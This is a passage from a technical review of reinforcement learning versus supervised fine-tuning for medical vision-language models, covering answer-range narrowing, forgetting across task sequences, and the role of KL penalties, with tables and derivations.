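Jeddi and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence than the ready-made models because they tested the same model before and after RL. They chose one task each for images of abdominal organs, colon tissue and the retina. For each task, they ran a variant of GRPO twice, once from the base model and once from OctoMed.

RL improved accuracy on the training task, but the model's initial Pass@16 limited the gain. Training on one view of the abdominal organs often raised accuracy on other views too, though runs that started from the base model more often lost some Pass@16. On a different kind of image, accuracy hardly changed and Pass@16 sometimes fell slightly, again mostly in runs from the base model.

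They turn these results into a staged rule. The developer picks a threshold $\tau$ and measures accuracy and Pass@K on a small validation set.

1. If Pass@K is below $\tau$, the developer first widens the model's range by SFT on examples close to the target task.
2. If Pass@K is at or above $\tau$, the developer applies RL to turn occasional successes into reliable ones.
3. During RL the developer keeps measuring Pass@K, and watches for a fall that would indicate too much sharpening.

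To test the rule, Jeddi and colleagues gave OctoMed further RL on 8,000 questions balanced across image types. Its average on six medical benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.9%, and the largest drop on any of them was half a point. They report this model's accuracy but not its Pass@K, and they didn't train the base model on the same 8,000 questions for comparison. The threshold also needs to be set carefully, because on four-option questions a model that guesses at random would pass any threshold up to 99% and go straight to RL.

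Other medical evidence on the value of SFT before RL is mixed. In *Toward Effective Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Medical VQA in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to two versions of a small VLM. The version already trained to follow instructions scored 58.0% on medical image questions, and the version without that training scored 51.6%. This supports doing some supervised training first, though not specifically medical training. But the developers of HuatuoGPT-3 skipped SFT, and MedVLThinker did worse with SFT than without it.

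### What happened to MedVLThinker

MedVLThinker-7B seems to be a clear case of forgetting. In tests by Jeddi and colleagues, it scored 64% on VQA-Rad, a set of radiology questions, compared with 74% for the base model. On PathVQA, which covers pathology, it scored 57.5%, compared with 65%. Most of the scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each benchmark had about 200 questions. The gaps would then be about 20 and 15 questions.

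Whether this counts as forgetting caused by RL depends on how the model was trained. In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained several versions directly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO, with no SFT stage. Their recommended version was trained only on text questions. Other versions were trained on PMC-VQA, a large set of questions that GPT-3.5 wrote about images in medical papers.

| RL training | PMC-VQA | PathVQA | VQA-Rad | Average of six benchmarks |
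|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.3 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 53.5 |
| Text only | 50.7 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 54.9 |
| Images | 55.4 | 57.1 | 63.5 | 53.7 |
| Text, then images | 56.4 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.8 |

The scores Jeddi and colleagues report look more like those of MedVLThinker's image version than those of the recommended version. The recommended version scored slightly higher on PathVQA than the starting model, so it would be wrong to say that it forgot pathology.

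The image versions did forget in the sense used here. RL on text and then images lowered accuracy on PathVQA by 17 points, while raising it by 7 points on PMC-VQA, the source of the image training questions. This happened despite a small KL penalty. Data quality is a likely cause, since SFT on the PMC-VQA data also lowered PathVQA accuracy, to 53.0%. Because Huang and colleagues measured only the model's most likely answer, their results don't show whether the right answers had become rare or had disappeared.

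Their results on SFT before RL go against the staged rule. SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model cut the average from 53.5% to 43.8%, and subsequent RL on images raised it only to 46.6%. SFT may widen a model's range only when the examples suit the model and the task.

The way the training questions were selected may also have narrowed the range of answers. Huang and colleagues had a 3B model try each question 16 times and dropped those it never got right. A question that this model answers correctly 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of being dropped.

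### Does RL add abilities or only reweight them?

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly makes a model better at finding answers it could already give. They found that the RL models' reasoning was already fairly probable under the starting models. SFT on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, added new ways of reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites further support from Karan and Du, who matched RL-trained models' performance without any training, by resampling from the starting model in a way that favoured probable answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that, on every benchmark, the models it compared spread their final answers less widely after RL.

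The main objection concerns Pass@K itself. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested a model on probability problems with only 30 possible answers. The untrained model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, as a guesser would. They propose Cover@$\tau$ instead, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the results were:

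| | Right at least 20% of the time | Right at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 22.7% | 12.0% |

By this measure, RL widened the range of problems the model could solve with any reliability. For a clinic that asks for one answer per patient, that reliability matters more than whether the model can succeed once in thousands of attempts.

Guessing doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, though. They read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems it rarely got right, and found a valid solution to 24 of them. The starting models also overtook the RL models in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

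Small samples can make an answer seem lost when it is only uncommon. If a model fails a question in all 16 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, according to the 95% confidence bound in *The Invisible Leash*.

Work from 2026 suggests the effect depends on the model's state before RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when SFT came before RL. When RL started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both Pass@1 and Pass@32 rose. The paper's explanation for the sharpening is that SFT had already shown the model correct solutions to the same questions, which left little for it to discover during RL. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a long RL run that kept extending a model's abilities on some difficult tasks but stalled on others.

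Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings by measuring, before RL, whether a model ever produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts and whether it can carry out each step separately. A model that does both needs only sharpening. If it can do the steps but never combines them, RL may teach the combination, provided a success turns up in the samples. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with small models, some had mastered every step but learned nothing from RL because they never sampled a full solution. A modest number of worked examples made the same RL training effective.

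The few medical results don't show that narrowing is inevitable. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in several subjects and averaged Pass@K over all values of $K$ up to 256. In competition mathematics this average fell from 0.302 to 0.273. On 897 diagnostic cases it rose slightly, from 0.682 to 0.686, but Pass@K was already levelling off at a high value in those cases, which makes narrowing harder to detect.

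*RSIMed* (2026) trained models to diagnose rare diseases from hospital records. After RL, the model solved 329 of 2,452 test cases that it had missed after SFT, and missed 98 that it had solved. RL can therefore make rare diagnoses more frequent when the training cases include them. Losses exceeded gains in *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a study of general reasoning, where the model lost the ability to solve 6.3% of the problems after GRPO and gained the ability to solve another 5.4%.

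### When agreement stops being reassuring

A common way to check a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Narrowing can make this check less reliable, because a model that has settled on one diagnosis regardless of the evidence will give consistent answers even when they are wrong. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with a more severe entropy collapse also had less accurate confidence.

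Reasoning before answering may narrow the range of answers further. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. In one test of hard science questions with four options, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Both modes used the same weights, so this is an effect of reasoning mode and not of RL, but a clinical model that reasons after RL training could be affected by both.

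### Methods that preserve diversity

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a small reward for spreading probability across tokens. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that such bonuses can make training unstable. They can also fail to widen the range of answers. In *The Invisible Leash*, some models had higher token entropy after RL but gave a narrower range of final answers. A clinical model could likewise vary its wording while repeating the same diagnosis.

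Entropy can fall without harm, since a model should become more certain as it learns. *Long-MDR* (2026) intervenes only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. It then returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

Dragoi and colleagues compared two more selective methods. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that reduce entropy most. It raised single-answer accuracy on their five kinds of mathematics problem to 28.3%, compared with 17.9% for GRPO. The other method, which gives extra reward to improbable correct answers, scored 17.0% and did worse than the untrained model on another benchmark.

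Hu and colleagues reward a model for varying its approach to a problem. They use a second language model to sort the sampled answers by approach, then divide each answer's advantage by $f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the number of answers with the same approach and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose four correct answers share one approach to a diagnosis, a fifth uses another, and three answers are wrong. GRPO gives all five correct answers an advantage of 0.77. With $\alpha=1$, the correction leaves the fifth at 0.77 and reduces the other four to 0.19 each. On the diagnostic cases, the method raised the average Pass@K from GRPO's 0.686 to 0.690, a much smaller gain than in mathematics, where it rose from 0.273 to 0.335.

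Reweighting can't help in the adrenal tumour case when all eight samples are wrong. Dong and colleagues add imitation training to RL. They keep the model's own reasoning, replace its final answer with the correct one, and train the model to give that answer. The weight of this extra training is 0.4 when all eight samples are wrong and falls to zero when all are right. On held-out medical image questions, accuracy was 36.6% before training, 44.7% with RL alone and 55.9% with the combined method. The researchers also report that when they instead added the correct answer to the group as another sample, the model learned to skip its reasoning.

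## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Developers can often teach a clinical model the same task by reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In 2025, several teams reported that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT, and some concluded that RL is inherently resistant to forgetting. In a July 2026 experiment on newer and less familiar tasks, RL also caused heavy forgetting, though less than SFT did.

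### Comparing the methods at equal accuracy

A model that barely learns a new task will also forget little, so a fair comparison needs models that have learned the same amount. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made such a comparison in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small general model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with the same prompts for RL and SFT. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, larger models wrote the reference answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

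The researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings. For each method, they plotted the best average score on six unrelated tests, in areas such as general knowledge and programming, at each level of accuracy on the new task. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores hardly changed under RL but fell under SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the old tests. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference when tested on opening and closing drawers. Larger models also lost performance under SFT, and in chemistry the loss was similar for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

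Lower scores can result from a change in answer format alone, so the researchers also compared how models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. The RL model scored 0.94 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. An SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56, so SFT had changed much more than the answer format.

### Distance from the starting model

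Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was a KL divergence, averaged over questions $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{new}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. A developer can compute this without any data from prior tasks.

This divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the GRPO penalty, which makes it sensitive to answers that training makes much less likely. In the earlier example of the missing test result, if training cut the probability of asking for the test from 0.5 to 0.01, the divergence would be 1.61 in this order and 0.64 in GRPO's order.

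Most of the evidence for this law comes from a toy task. The researchers trained a small network on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network had to name any digit of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The task therefore had many equally good solutions, as open clinical questions often do. RL left the network free to choose among them, while one SFT version trained it to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit.

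Across about 500 runs per method, RL and SFT fell on the same curve. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), while measures of weight change explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

If distance determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its reference answers are close to the model's own outputs. The researchers tested this by computing an "oracle" distribution of labels for each digit, which was always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the starting network's distribution. This amounts to removing the wrong labels and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. SFT on labels drawn from the oracle distribution forgot less than RL did at the same accuracy, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers it led the model towards.

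### Why RL tends to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem. It concerns policy gradient methods, the family of RL methods that includes GRPO, in the simple case where an answer scores 1 or 0. Suppose a model samples many answers and discards the wrong ones. The remaining answers follow the model's own probabilities, rescaled so that the correct answers add up to 1. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model. Each RL update moves the model towards it, and under certain conditions repeated updates end at

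$$\pi^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^{*}\cap\Pi}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $P^{*}$ is the set of policies that always succeed and $\Pi$ the set of policies the model can represent. In words, RL reaches the successful policy closest to the starting model.

In another case, two tests are acceptable, and the starting model proposes one far more often than the other. The table compares three policies that never propose a wrong test.

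| Policy | Common correct test | Rare correct test | Wrong tests | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Closest successful policy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| SFT, common test as reference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| SFT, rare test as reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

All three would get full marks. But if the doctors who write the reference answers prefer a test the model rarely proposes, SFT moves the model more than three times as far as necessary.

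The theorem requires the representable policies to form an exponential family, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge is not generally true of neural networks. It also requires each update to fit the rescaled distribution exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. An ordinary gradient step moves only part of the way to that distribution, and this changes the outcome even in the small example. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a model trained by policy gradient to 95% accuracy proposes the common test with probability 0.89 and the rare one with probability 0.06. With further training, the probability of the common test approaches 1.

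This is the sharpening described in the previous section. The model ends at a distance of 0.92, the same as after SFT on the common test and well below the 2.30 after SFT on the rare one. The theorem is therefore best taken as explaining why RL tends to avoid distant solutions, though it doesn't necessarily find the closest one.

### What makes the difference

GRPO differs from SFT in at least two ways. It learns from on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model, and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used four training objectives on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of these two differences. One was 1–0 REINFORCE, a simple RL method that samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. Another was SimPO, which trains the model to prefer correct answers over wrong ones, both taken from outside the model.

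| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Outside the model | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The source of the answers mattered and the wrong answers did not. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained each one on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop on the other tasks. For SFT, a larger Llama model wrote the reference answers. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were:

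| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

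Dropping the KL penalty made little difference in most comparisons. A plain version of REINFORCE, which uses raw rewards instead of GRPO's advantages, learned less than GRPO but usually forgot just as little.

The tests for forgetting included two sets of safety prompts, because further training often weakens a model's safety behaviour. But Chen and colleagues report only the average drop across all the tests, so their results don't show whether RL preserved safety. After training on general knowledge, for example, the average covers five tests, so a 10-point loss on one safety set wouldn't show in the average if the other four tests gained a total of 10 points.

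They also examined how recent the model's own answers have to be. In one version of SFT, the starting model wrote answers once, and training used the correct ones. This caused heavy forgetting. After learning general knowledge this way, Llama 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned about as much as with ordinary SFT.

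The theory does not easily explain why the one-off version failed. Correct answers sampled from the starting model follow the distribution that the theorem identifies as closest, and SFT on that distribution beat RL in the digit task. The results probably differ because a language model has many more possible answers. The digit network has ten labels, so a modest sample represents the distribution well. A language model can word a correct answer in a great many ways, and Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per question. Repeated training on those few wordings can move the model far from its starting point. New samples prevent this because they reflect how the model has changed.

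The KL law also held less well in their experiments. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Qwen 1.5B lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 after SFT on its own answers to the knowledge questions, while Llama 1B lost nothing at a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on arithmetic. Pooling tasks with answers of different lengths may explain some of this mismatch, since longer answers allow larger divergences. But the circuit study by Rojas Nunez and colleagues is another exception to the law, because its RL model kept more of its abilities than the SFT model despite moving further.

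Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, prefer another explanation. They define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as $g^{\top}Fg$, where $F$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's answers on old tasks depend on each weight. They then derive

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{risk}(g_{\mathrm{RL}})\big]\approx\mathrm{Var}[r]\cdot\mathrm{risk}(g_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

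where $r$ is the reward. The variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most ¼, so on average an RL update should carry at most a quarter of the risk of an SFT update. The derivation assumes that the size of an answer's advantage is unrelated to its effect on old tasks. It also assumes that the model's own answers affect old tasks about as much as the reference answer does.

More seriously, the formula doesn't describe standard GRPO. The variance appears because the formula uses the reward minus its mean as the advantage. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance. In the spironolactone example, the average squared advantage of the eight answers is 1, even though the variance of their rewards is 0.19. The formula also compares single updates, and RL may need many more updates than supervised fine-tuning. Lai and colleagues describe the mechanism as protecting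 old knowledge when the model is uncertain, but their formula assigns the highest risk to questions the model is uncertain about, since those have the largest variance.

The content of the training data may also matter. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues used jigsaw puzzles to study forgetting and looked for its cause in the data. According to Lai and colleagues, they found that SFT forgets less when its reference answers include reasoning. This is compatible with the on-policy explanation if the added reasoning resembles what the model would write itself. The finding also means that a comparison can exaggerate RL's advantage if the RL model reasons before answering and the SFT model learns only short answers.

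On-policy data is the best supported of these explanations, because two teams varied it independently of RL's other features and got the same result. It also suggests when RL should forget. Chen and colleagues simulated a model whose probability distribution had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one that training had to move to the new task. RL moved the second peak and left the old one nearly intact, whereas SFT with a high learning rate took probability from the old peak. When they placed the target further away, RL began to forget as well. When the model had only one peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT.

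### Training on one task after another

Hospitals' needs change, so a clinical model may go through many rounds of training. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven image tasks in a row with either SFT or GRPO. The sixth task was PathVQA, the pathology benchmark. By the end, the SFT model scored an average of 10.4 points below its best on each task, and the GRPO model scored 2.3 points below. On a test of college-level questions with images, the starting model scored 52.1%, the SFT model 40.1% and the GRPO model 54.2%.

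RL had some weaknesses that these averages don't show. It learned pathology much less well than SFT, with a final PathVQA score of 41.3% compared with 62.2%. Only one task followed PathVQA, so the experiment provides little evidence of how long either model would keep what it had learned. Another RL method, ReMax, lost 12 points on a general knowledge test when the model reasoned first, compared with 17 for SFT. The learning rate for SFT was also ten times that for RL, and high rates tend to increase forgetting.

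Lai and colleagues got a clearer medical result from a smaller experiment, in which they trained a text model on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and then on school mathematics. After the mathematics training, the model scored 60.7% on the medical questions with GRPO and 49.6% with SFT. By their measure of forgetting, it lost 1.2 points with GRPO and 8.7 with SFT.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that such results make RL look too safe. The image datasets in the seven-task sequence were two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material in pretraining, and skills a model already has are easier to keep. They therefore built MRCL, a benchmark of five tasks released between May and October 2025. The sequence starts with multiple-choice questions about medical images from MedBookVQA,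 here covering symptom recognition and surgery, and continues with maze navigation, mathematics, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. The starting model generally assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers in these tasks than to those in the older sequence.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B and includes GSPO, a second RL method related to GRPO. The last column averages 11 scores from benchmarks not used in training.

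| Training | Mean accuracy just after each task | Mean accuracy at the end | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

Both means include the final task, which the model has had no chance to forget. On the four earlier tasks alone, the average loss was 28 points for SFT, 14 for GRPO and 18 for GSPO. The worst RL result was in navigation, where GRPO raised the model's score from 20.8% to 46.1%, but training on mathematics then cut it to 11.0%.

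Luo and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the earlier work, but their data also show an advantage for RL, since GSPO learned more than SFT and forgot less. The disagreement over KL divergence is also smaller than it looks. Luo and colleagues describe *RL's Razor* as partly crediting the KL penalty, but its experiments used no penalty, and its claim was about how far the model ends up from where it started. The next section discusses their own objection, that a model can stay close to the original on the new task without staying close on old ones.

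They changed more than the age of the tasks, so the cause of the larger losses is unclear. They also used a newer model and an RL learning rate five times that of Lai and colleagues, and their main GRPO runs had no KL penalty. The simulation with distant targets makes unfamiliar tasks a plausible cause, but confirming this would take an experiment that varies only familiarity.

Evidence from image classification, the form that many medical imaging tasks take, also suggests that RL is not immune to forgetting. Luo and colleagues cite the paper that introduced the RL method RaPO (Lou et al., 2026) as showing that RL forgets a non-negligible amount in this setting.

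### How long the medical skill lasted

MedBookVQA came first in the MRCL sequence, so its scores show how well the model retained a newly learned medical skill during training on four other subjects. The table gives these scores for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| After training on | SFT | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 57.4 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| MedBookVQA | 74.2 | 71.0 | 69.3 |
| Navigation | 72.5 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
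| Mathematics | 69.1 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 43.0 | 63.2 | 61.8 |
| Financial charts | 52.1 | 60.6 | 58.4 |

The starting scores differ because the SFT model answered directly and the RL models reasoned first, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training method with that of the answer style. In the older seven-task sequence, GRPO ended with nearly the same average without reasoning (59.4%) as with it (60.0%), so reasoning probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

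The SFT model gained 17 points on the medical questions and then lost 22, ending below its starting score. The GRPO model gained 22 and then lost 10, keeping about half of its gain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 589 questions, which would make the losses 130 questions for SFT and 61 for GRPO. The final scores of the GRPO and GSPO models differed by about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

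Most of the SFT model's loss came after the jigsaw puzzles, when its score fell by 26 points. It recovered 9 points after the financial charts, although neither task taught it any medicine. Some of the knowledge must therefore have survived the puzzles even though the model didn't use it in its answers. The RL models declined more gradually and did not recover. They may have slowly lost the knowledge itself, but the pattern doesn't prove this, because Luo and colleagues did not try to bring the lost answers back with other prompts or brief retraining.

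One of their examples concerns a scan of the retina. Just after its medical training, the GSPO model identified the type of scan, described a bright band beneath the retina and correctly chose "hyperreflective material". After training on the financial charts, it described a grey "hump", listed conditions in which such a shape can occur, and chose "hyporeflective fluid", which would look dark. The model still gave reasons for its answer but no longer used the brightness that decides the question. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

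The advantage of RL was smaller in larger models. The table compares accuracy on MedBookVQA just after medical training with accuracy at the end of the sequence.

| Model size (weights) | SFT | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 67.7 → 35.7 | 63.8 → 52.3 | 68.3 → 55.5 |
| 4 billion | 74.2 → 52.1 | 71.0 → 60.6 | 69.3 → 58.4 |
| 8 billion | 79.5 → 62.3 | 71.7 → 61.3 | 72.3 → 61.1 |

Models trained with RL lost between 10 and 13 points at every size, while the loss under SFT fell from 32 to 17. The largest model forgot more under SFT but also learned more, so its final scores under the two methods were nearly equal. This result alone gives a developer who cares about final performance no reason to prefer RL.

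RL had no consistent advantage over SFT on hallucination either. POPE, one of the outside benchmarks, tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, an error that could put a false finding into a scan report. The 4B model scored 87.2 before training, 84.6 after SFT, 83.7 after GRPO and 80.8 after GSPO. At the other two sizes, the RL models scored slightly higher than the SFT model.

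### What carries over to medicine

Measurements from both sides show that RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT but can still cause a great deal. In the medical results, models trained with RL lost less of what they had learned about exam questions than models trained with SFT, and less on MedBookVQA at all three model sizes. In the MedVLThinker results described earlier, RL also lowered PathVQA accuracy less than SFT on the same image questions did.

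None of these experiments trained a model on one medical task and then on a related one, as hospitals would often want to do. In the MRCL sequence, the later tasks were mazes, mathematics, puzzles and charts. SFT experiments suggest that training on new material does the most damage to closely related knowledge. If the same is true of RL, a model that learns to read one kind of eye scan and then another could lose more of the first skill than these results suggest.

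The comparisons also treat RL and SFT as alternatives, whereas clinical developers usually apply RL after SFT. By then, SFT may already have caused the larger loss of ability. Luo and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues (2025) in which RL restored some abilities that SFT had damaged, but in MedVLThinker, RL on images recovered less than a third of what was lost during SFT. RL can also remove behaviors that SFT taught, as when MedAgent-R1 stopped supporting its claims with sources.

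The most practical finding for developers who need SFT is that training a model on its own recent answers causes less forgetting than training it on another model's. A team could have the model answer clinical questions, keep the answers that doctors or a reliable check approve, and collect new ones before each pass through the data. This works only on questions the model already answers correctly some of the time. If a guideline introduces a drug the model has never encountered, neither RL nor training on its own answers will teach it about that drug. The developer then has to train it on outside text, which causes the most forgetting.

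## Keeping the model's answers close to those of the starting model

RL usually moves a model less than SFT does, but the reward doesn't limit how far the model moves. Developers can use the KL penalty to discourage large departures from the starting model, and clipping and related methods to restrict each update.

### What the penalty permits

For a question $x$, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

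where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the price of distance. With $\beta=0.1$, each extra unit of divergence has to bring at least 0.1 of extra reward. The best policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^{*}$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^{*}$.

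Suppose a correct answer starts with a probability of 0.2 and receives a reward of 1, while every other answer receives 0. With $\beta=1$, the correct answer's weight becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, against 0.8 for all the others combined, so its optimal probability is 0.54/1.34 = 0.40. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier rises from 2.72 to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the optimal probability exceeds 0.999.

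Developers often choose much smaller coefficients. At $\beta=0.04$, the value that Luo and colleagues used, even a correct answer that began with a probability of one in a billion would end at 0.99. Standard GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so this at least doubles the value of a correct answer relative to the penalty. At these settings, the penalty hardly restricts where training could eventually end. The length of training and whether the correct answer ever appears among the samples matter more.

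Even a small penalty affects which correct answers the model keeps giving. The optimal policy multiplies their starting probabilities by the same factor, so two acceptable tests that start at 0.40 and 0.10 keep their ratio of four to one. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this policy approaches the closest successful policy from the previous section, which gives the tests probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. With no penalty, training can drift towards the common test alone. But a small $\beta$ pulls only weakly towards the four-to-one ratio, and training may end long before this has much effect.

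### The two directions of KL divergence

The objective above puts the trained policy first, an order often called reverse KL. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, is the order that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best probability of a correct answer under each. For a starting probability $q$ and rewards of 0 and 1,

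$$p_{\mathrm{reverse}}=\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-q},\qquad p_{\mathrm{forward}}=\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}$$

In both cases, the relative probabilities of the unrewarded answers stay the same. Suppose only the right diagnosis earns a reward, and the starting model gives it with probability 0.2, asks for a missing test with probability 0.1, and gives a wrong diagnosis with probability 0.7.

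| $\beta$ | Right diagnosis, reverse | Right diagnosis, forward | Asks for the test, reverse | Asks for the test, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92% | 0.002% | 1.0% |
| 0.04 | almost 100% | 97% | almost 0% | 0.4% |

With $\beta=0.1$, a model fully trained under reverse KL would ask for the test once in 44,000 answers, compared with once in 100 under forward KL. Forward KL keeps more of the cautious behaviour but also more of the wrong diagnoses.

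GRPO's written objective contains reverse KL, but implementations usually hold the sampled answers fixed and differentiate the estimate $x-\log x-1$ described earlier, which on average gives the gradient of forward KL. In the earlier example, where RL raised the probability of a diagnosis from 0.5 to 0.9, the pull back on the score is 0.40 with this gradient and 0.20 with the gradient of the written objective. But the pull depends on sampling the answer that training has made rare. Once the model asks for the test only 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no such request, and in those groups the penalty does almost nothing to make the request more likely again.

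The paper also compares the two directions by training three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, and measuring how much mathematics they retained. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 is the score before chat training, and 0 is the score after GRPO without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training, and 100 is the score after GRPO without a penalty.

| Weights | Mathematics, reverse | Mathematics, forward | Chat, reverse | Chat, forward |
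|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68 | 71 | 85 | 93 |
| 1.7 billion | 26 | 73 | 102 | 98 |
| 4 billion | −340 | 45 | 78 | 102 |

Forward KL retained more than reverse KL at every model size. With the largest model, reverse KL did worse than no penalty, although the scale exaggerates differences when the run without a penalty lost little. These results may not apply to the ordinary penalty. The paper's method, CoKL, applies its penalty to a separate set of questions that the reference model can answer correctly, so it is partly a form of replay. The other penalties probably used the same set, since the paper describes them as differing only in the penalty term.

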